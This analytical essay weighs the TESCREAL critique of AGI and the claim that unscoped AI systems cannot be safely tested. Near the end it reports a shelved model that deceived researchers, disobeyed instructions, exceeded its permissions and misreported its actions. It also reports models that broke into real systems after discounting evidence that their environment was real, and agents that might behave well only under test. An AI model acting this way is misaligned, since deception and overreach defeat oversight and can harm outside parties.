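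The argument for a single bundle relies on published books and public donations and does not require anyone to have plotted anything, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for it. The closest the special issue comes to describing secrecy is Ahmed's remark to Hendrix that people on the forums sometimes advise each other not to mention a project's link to Effective Altruism. Ahmed considers this a reason to have an acronym.

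The point about incompatible beliefs is stronger. The Extropians wanted free markets to steer the future, and Hughes does not. Torres told Hendrix that leftists in the transhumanist community had not contributed much to the TESCREAL movement, and that a more libertarian strain had influenced the AGI race. This is probably true, but it also means that a person can be a committed transhumanist, and even lead a transhumanist organization, without belonging to the TESCREAL bundle, even though the T stands for transhumanism.

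Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, has made a similar complaint, joking that he has never met a cosmist yet is apparently in cahoots with them. Habryka is about as central to Rationalism as anyone except Yudkowsky, so this suggests that cosmism has little to do with the movement's daily life. Gebru and Torres could answer that people can pick up ideas without meeting those who hold them. Goertzel popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", and people who have never heard of his cosmist manifesto use it every day. But that shows Goertzel's importance to the history of AGI, not an alliance with Habryka.

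Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) offer the most independent and mildest criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They share much of Gebru's outlook. They want democratic control over what AI companies build, and they criticize the racist and ableist history of intelligence testing. But they list Gebru and Torres's published paper among the works of AGI skeptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

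Definitions of AGI differ a great deal. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Other researchers ask whether a robot could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Someone who wants a machine that makes money may have little in common with Goertzel, who wanted a successor to humanity. Gebru and Torres quote several conflicting definitions and criticize the whole effort to build AGI for the confusion. People who disagree about what AGI is can still want it for the same reason, but showing that they do requires evidence for each company.

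### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

Yudkowsky and Andreessen are the hardest pair to fit into one bundle. Yudkowsky expects an AGI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and wants an international treaty that would permit military strikes on data centers to prevent it. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation and blames people who delay it for the deaths it could have prevented.

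Torres answers that the two camps agree about what future humanity should pursue and differ mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Brennan accepts much of this. Both men think that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI will do a lot to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Torres replied that October in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that the two really want superintelligence as quickly as possible but don't think we are ready yet. An account in Arc Magazine partly supports this, since Yudkowsky and Soares do consider a safe superintelligence desirable in the end and think more intelligent, re-engineered descendants of ours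 might manage to build one. But Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts it above 95%. Both call for an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which is hard to reconcile with wanting superintelligence as quickly as possible.

The two camps share a history. Torres pointed out to Hendrix that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started and find funding, and that Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI. Yudkowsky is the best-known opponent of the race to build AGI, and his role in starting it is much easier to understand if you know the circle he moved in.

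The TESCREAL label helps explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think AI matters more than almost anything else, but it doesn't help predict what they want done about it. A senator who knows only that a witness is a TESCREAList can't tell whether the witness will ask for a ban on the next model or an end to regulation. Andreessen's own position, accelerationism, isn't one of the seven movements. Torres remarked in 2023 that the acronym might have to get clunkier to include it.

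### A sum with 10⁵⁸ people

One of Torres's main reasons for calling the bundle dangerous is a piece of arithmetic. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ people, living as digital minds in computer simulations. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁸, a billionth of a billionth. To get the expected number of lives it saves, multiply the two:

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁴⁰

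About 8 × 10⁹ people are alive now, so the project would be worth about 10³⁰ times as much as saving all of them from certain death. Torres fears that someone who believes this could justify doing almost anything to people alive today.

Bostrom has published a similar calculation. It assumes a 1% chance of 10⁵² future lives and reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. Bostrom values this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The figures Torres quotes actually give 10³⁰. An error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust this kind of argument.

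A person can reject the sum by denying that possible people count as much as living ones. The sum is also impractical because nobody can measure a project's effect on extinction risk to eighteen decimal places. A project that seems to lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁸ might just as easily raise it by that much, which by the same sum would mean losing 10⁴⁰ lives.

Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on such sums. Philosophers in these movements call them "Pascal's mugging", regard them as an embarrassing paradox, and write papers trying to resolve it. Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that at some point they stop following an argument even if they can't find its flaw. The people who devote their careers to AI risk generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and consider a disaster a real possibility. Brennan concludes that the real dispute with Torres is over how likely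 an AI catastrophe is.

The numbers support Brennan here. If the chance that AI kills everyone alive is 10%, the expected toll is 800 million people, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would cut that by 80 million. People can find that worth doing without counting any future people. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight people, and the risk could only be a priority if the 10⁵⁸ future people are counted.

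Still, Brennan goes too far in saying that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Gebru recalls someone telling her, more than ten years before the 2023 event, that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence made preventing it the most important task in the world, because so many people would live in the future. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, since that would leave a chance of "reaching the stars someday". A person who cared only about the living would also prefer a terrible war to extinction, but probably wouldn't give reaching the stars as a reason.

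## The claim that pursuing AGI makes AI systems unsafe

The last step of the argument in "The TESCREAL bundle" concerns existing AI systems. Gebru and Torres argue that companies pursuing a "machine-god" have ended up selling systems with no defined set of uses, which they call unscoped, and that nobody can make such systems safe. They don't claim that anyone has built an AGI. They want researchers to build well-scoped systems instead, with a stated purpose that engineers can test.

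### Four harms

In Jaiswal's summary, the argument begins with the claim that if the makers of a system say it can do any task, no one can design tests to show what people should and shouldn't use it for. Gebru later gave an example in *Frugal AI*, an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the power of big technology companies. Older speech-recognition programs misheard words, but they didn't make up whole passages. OpenAI's Whisper, a single model that transcribes and translates many languages, sometimes does. Gebru described a recording in which someone said they thought a man was wearing a necklace. Whisper's transcript had him holding a "terror knife" and killing a bunch of people. Doctors have used Whisper for notes on patients, and no one can find such mistakes without the recording.

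Whisper is an awkward example, though, because its task is fairly clear. It transcribes speech, and anyone with the recording can check the transcript. The case shows that a broad model can introduce a new kind of error into an old task, but not that the error is impossible to test for.

Gebru and Torres also object to the resources used in pursuing AGI. They cite research on the environmental damage from models that companies advertise as steps toward AGI, and add that the datasets have grown so large that builders are less likely to document them or understand what is in them. They argue that the race to build AGI takes resources from marginalized groups, who also suffer more than their share of the environmental damage and the bad outputs.

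The point about documentation is good, and it matters for testing too. A company that doesn't know what is in its training data can't tell whether a model solved a test problem or was trained on the answer. The claim about who suffers is harder to assess because it requires evidence about who lives near the power plants and data centers, and about how much of the damage comes from the AGI race rather than the rest of computing.

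Gebru and Torres also argue that describing AI systems as human-like helps companies avoid responsibility for how they treat workers and users. At the 2023 Truthdig event, Gebru talked about Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of them said that five months of this work had damaged his mental state so badly that he lost his family. Someone who thinks ChatGPT avoids vile text through its own judgment is unlikely to ask about the workers who had to read such text to filter it.

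Her example about users was OpenAI's tool for detecting AI-written text. People had used detectors of this kind to accuse students of cheating, sometimes falsely, and OpenAI quietly withdrew its own. But these detectors are very well-scoped, with the single job of estimating whether a machine wrote a text. That made them easy to test, but they still hurt people because they did the job badly and people trusted their results.

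Gebru and Torres call the fourth harm co-opting safety. A company that talks about protecting humanity from a future AGI can present itself as an AI safety organization while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. In 2023 Gebru gave OpenAI as an example. The company had told the US Congress that AI needed regulation, but when the European Union moved to regulate AI, OpenAI said it might have to leave the EU. Gebru also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had told CNN that her concerns about language models were minuscule compared to his.

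OpenAI's behavior looks bad, but it is weak evidence of a trick, since a company can sincerely want one law and dislike another. Hinton's remark is better evidence of what bothers Gebru. If the danger is human extinction, almost any other complaint will seem small, including one about the company warning of it.

### What a test plan can specify

In the AI Now Institute interview, Gebru contrasted speech recognition, where engineers know what should go in and what should come out, with ChatGPT, which can take any input and produce any output. Writing a test plan for each is the easiest way to see the difference.

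Suppose a broadcaster wants to transcribe its archive of interviews in Māori. (Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organization that Gebru admires, gathers Māori language data for tools of its own and refused to license it to an American company.) The plan can say that the input is recorded speech in Māori and the output is the words spoken, with nothing added. Testers take a random sample of the archive, have fluent speakers transcribe it, and compare. The usual measure is the word error rate:

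word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If the speakers said 1,000 words and the program got 30 wrong, missed 10 and added 10, the error rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The plan can require the program to meet a pass mark for each dialect and age group. It can also rule out uses that nobody has tested, such as court records.

The word error rate would be poor at catching Whisper's problem. An invented ten-word sentence about a murder only raises the rate in this example from 5% to 6%. So the plan needs a separate test for invented passages, and here too the testers can say something exact. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen recordings and find no inventions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one recording in 1,000 in the archive has one. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests.)

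If the product is a general assistant, which answers questions, writes programs and operates other software, testers can still check its medical answers against doctors' answers, or count how often it helps someone who asks for a bomb recipe. But they have no archive to sample from, and they can learn little about its tax advice from 3,000 good answers about medicine. The company could sample last month's conversations, which would give a fair idea of how the assistant does on average, but people keep finding new uses. A sample of 3,000 would also almost certainly miss a disaster that occurs in one conversation in a million.

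Gebru compares the general assistant to a vehicle designed to carry one person, a hundred people, or helicopters, by land or by sea. No sensible engineer would build such a vehicle, but engineers do build personal computers, which also have no defined set of uses. A chip maker can specify the correct result of each operation, such as adding two numbers, but nobody can specify the correct response to every possible request. So some general-purpose machines can be tested, but a general assistant is much harder to test than most.

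A buyer can partly solve this problem by defining the scope that the seller left out. A hospital that uses a general assistant only to draft discharge letters can write a test plan nearly as specific as the one for the Māori archive. This weakens the claim that unscoped systems are unsafe for every use, but it doesn't help the millions of people who ask a chatbot at home whatever they like.

Scope is also a matter of degree. Gebru criticizes Meta's No Language Left Behind, a model that translates between 200 languages, 55 of them African. Translation is a single job, and Meta can test it one language at a time. Gebru objects that investors told small African language companies to close because "Facebook has solved it," which is a serious complaint about market power rather than safety.

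### The same case without eugenics

The paper's argument about testing does not depend on its history of ideas, from Francis Galton's eugenics to transhumanism. A test plan for a general assistant would be just as hard to write if its developers knew nothing about transhumanism.

Gebru had made much of the case years earlier without the history of eugenics. The linguist Emily Bender, her co-author on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", summarized that 2021 paper on a conference slide that did not mention eugenics. Bender (2022) listed environmental harm and environmental racism, expense that excludes some researchers, badly documented data full of dominant viewpoints, and text that misleads people or reproduces oppression.

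The history could still explain why companies want one system for everything. But Gebru offered a simpler explanation in the AI Now Institute interview. She said the big companies see their huge stores of data and chips as a competitive advantage, so they have no reason to look for methods that need less of either. Any profit-seeking company with a lot of chips would have that motive, whatever its founders believed about posthumans.

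Two critiques of AGI from 2025 hardly use the eugenics argument. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The term falsely implies that researchers agree on a goal. It encourages bad science, since a vague goal leads to experiments that can't fail. It also hides political choices behind technical language, lets money and luck determine the field's goals, and excludes people from the discussion. The trap closest to Gebru and Torres's argument is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which makes the decision more work later.

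Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite "The TESCREAL bundle" only in passing, in lists of works on the motives and incentives behind AGI. They show that the case against AGI as a goal does not depend on the bundle. The group does have ties to Gebru and Torres, as its sixteen authors include Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. Mitchell said in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that AGI works as a story that lets people put their own interests first.

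Their remedy is also looser than Gebru and Torres's. They recommend specific goals, many different approaches, and a wider range of people choosing among them. A researcher could follow these recommendations and still build a fairly general system, as long as they first said what it was for and how to tell if it worked.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is about money and power. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a machine that will supposedly solve everything can be used to justify any harm or expense today. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't organized to solve climate change anyway. The institute interprets his remark as a case for building more data centers and waiting for AGI to solve the problem. This argument connects a belief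 to a harm much more directly than the argument about eugenics does. The institute also mentions an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits, which seems to be a commercial goal rather than a plan for transcending humanity.

The AI Now Institute says in *Artificial Power* that earlier automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice concentrated power in much the same way. Those systems were mostly narrow tools, so if the institute is right, well-scoped systems would fix the testing problem but leave much of the power problem unsolved.

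Some people who fear AGI want a remedy that resembles Gebru and Torres's. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping work on AGI and superintelligence and building "Tool AI" instead. His organization published the 2023 pause letter that Gebru criticized. Aguirre argues from the danger of losing control, and concedes that a tool isn't automatically safe, comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Unlike Gebru, who doesn't see why anyone needs chatbots at all, he would allow general systems that answer questions without acting on their own.

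Some of the same people also doubt that testing can work. In April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio warned in the journal Science that regulators should prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested." They meant very capable agents, which might behave well only during tests or do damage while being tested. Gebru had lamented in 2023 that Yoshua Bengio, whom she knew, had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode". Gebru and Bengio are closer on whether tests can make the most ambitious AI systems safe than either camp's rhetoric suggests.

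### General systems in 2026

The critics had a stronger case about safety than about ability. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models" and endorsed the view that such models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. It compared the AGI race to the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s with little result. But general models now do a great deal of useful work, including proving major open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate hard problems, which had no earlier proof to remix. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in a post called *The Mathocalypse*.

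This doesn't refute the argument about testing, since a system can be brilliant and unsafe. But mathematicians have another way to get reliable work from a system that nobody can fully test. A proof-checking program can verify each step of a finished proof, so they don't have to trust the system that wrote it. No such program exists for checking discharge letters or marriage advice.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct test of Gebru and Torres's claim. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't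 quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done. Neither requires a list of everything the model might be for, because an agent should stay within its permissions and tell the truth about its actions whether it is booking a flight or fixing a database. So the claim that nobody can design appropriate tests for an unscoped system is too strong. Testers can check for some kinds of bad behavior across many tasks, and a company can act on the results even if that means giving up a launch.

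The tests still fall well short of what the Māori transcriber gets. They showed that the model did worse than the previous one, but not how safe the previous one was. They also caught one fault, which gives little indication of how many others they missed.

In a September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The tests themselves caused harm, which was one of the risks that worried Cohen and his co-authors. A badly configured test of a speech recognizer, by contrast, gives a wrong error rate without breaking into outside systems.

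### Outside testing and "regulatory capture"

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests themselves and decided what to do about the results. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed changing this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies, put independent evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors.

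Sacks and Gebru have little in common politically, but the charge is close to her fourth complaint. Both suspect that a company warning about its own product is serving its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones. But Gebru and Torres say that safety talk helps companies evade accountability, and a law that let outsiders test Anthropic's models and stop its training runs would make Anthropic more accountable, whatever Amodei's motives. Much would depend on who picks the testers, whether they can publish their findings, and whether small companies have to pay for the same inspections.

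Tests for catastrophic risks would also leave out most of what Gebru asked for in 2023. An evaluator checking whether a model can escape its test environment, for example, would have no reason to check what the company paid the people who filtered its outputs. Gebru wanted companies to prove that they had not trained their systems on stolen data, and to use people's work only if those people had opted in. She also wanted to make it harder for companies to exploit labor. She said existing agencies could enforce much of this because AI companies are normal corporations in these respects.
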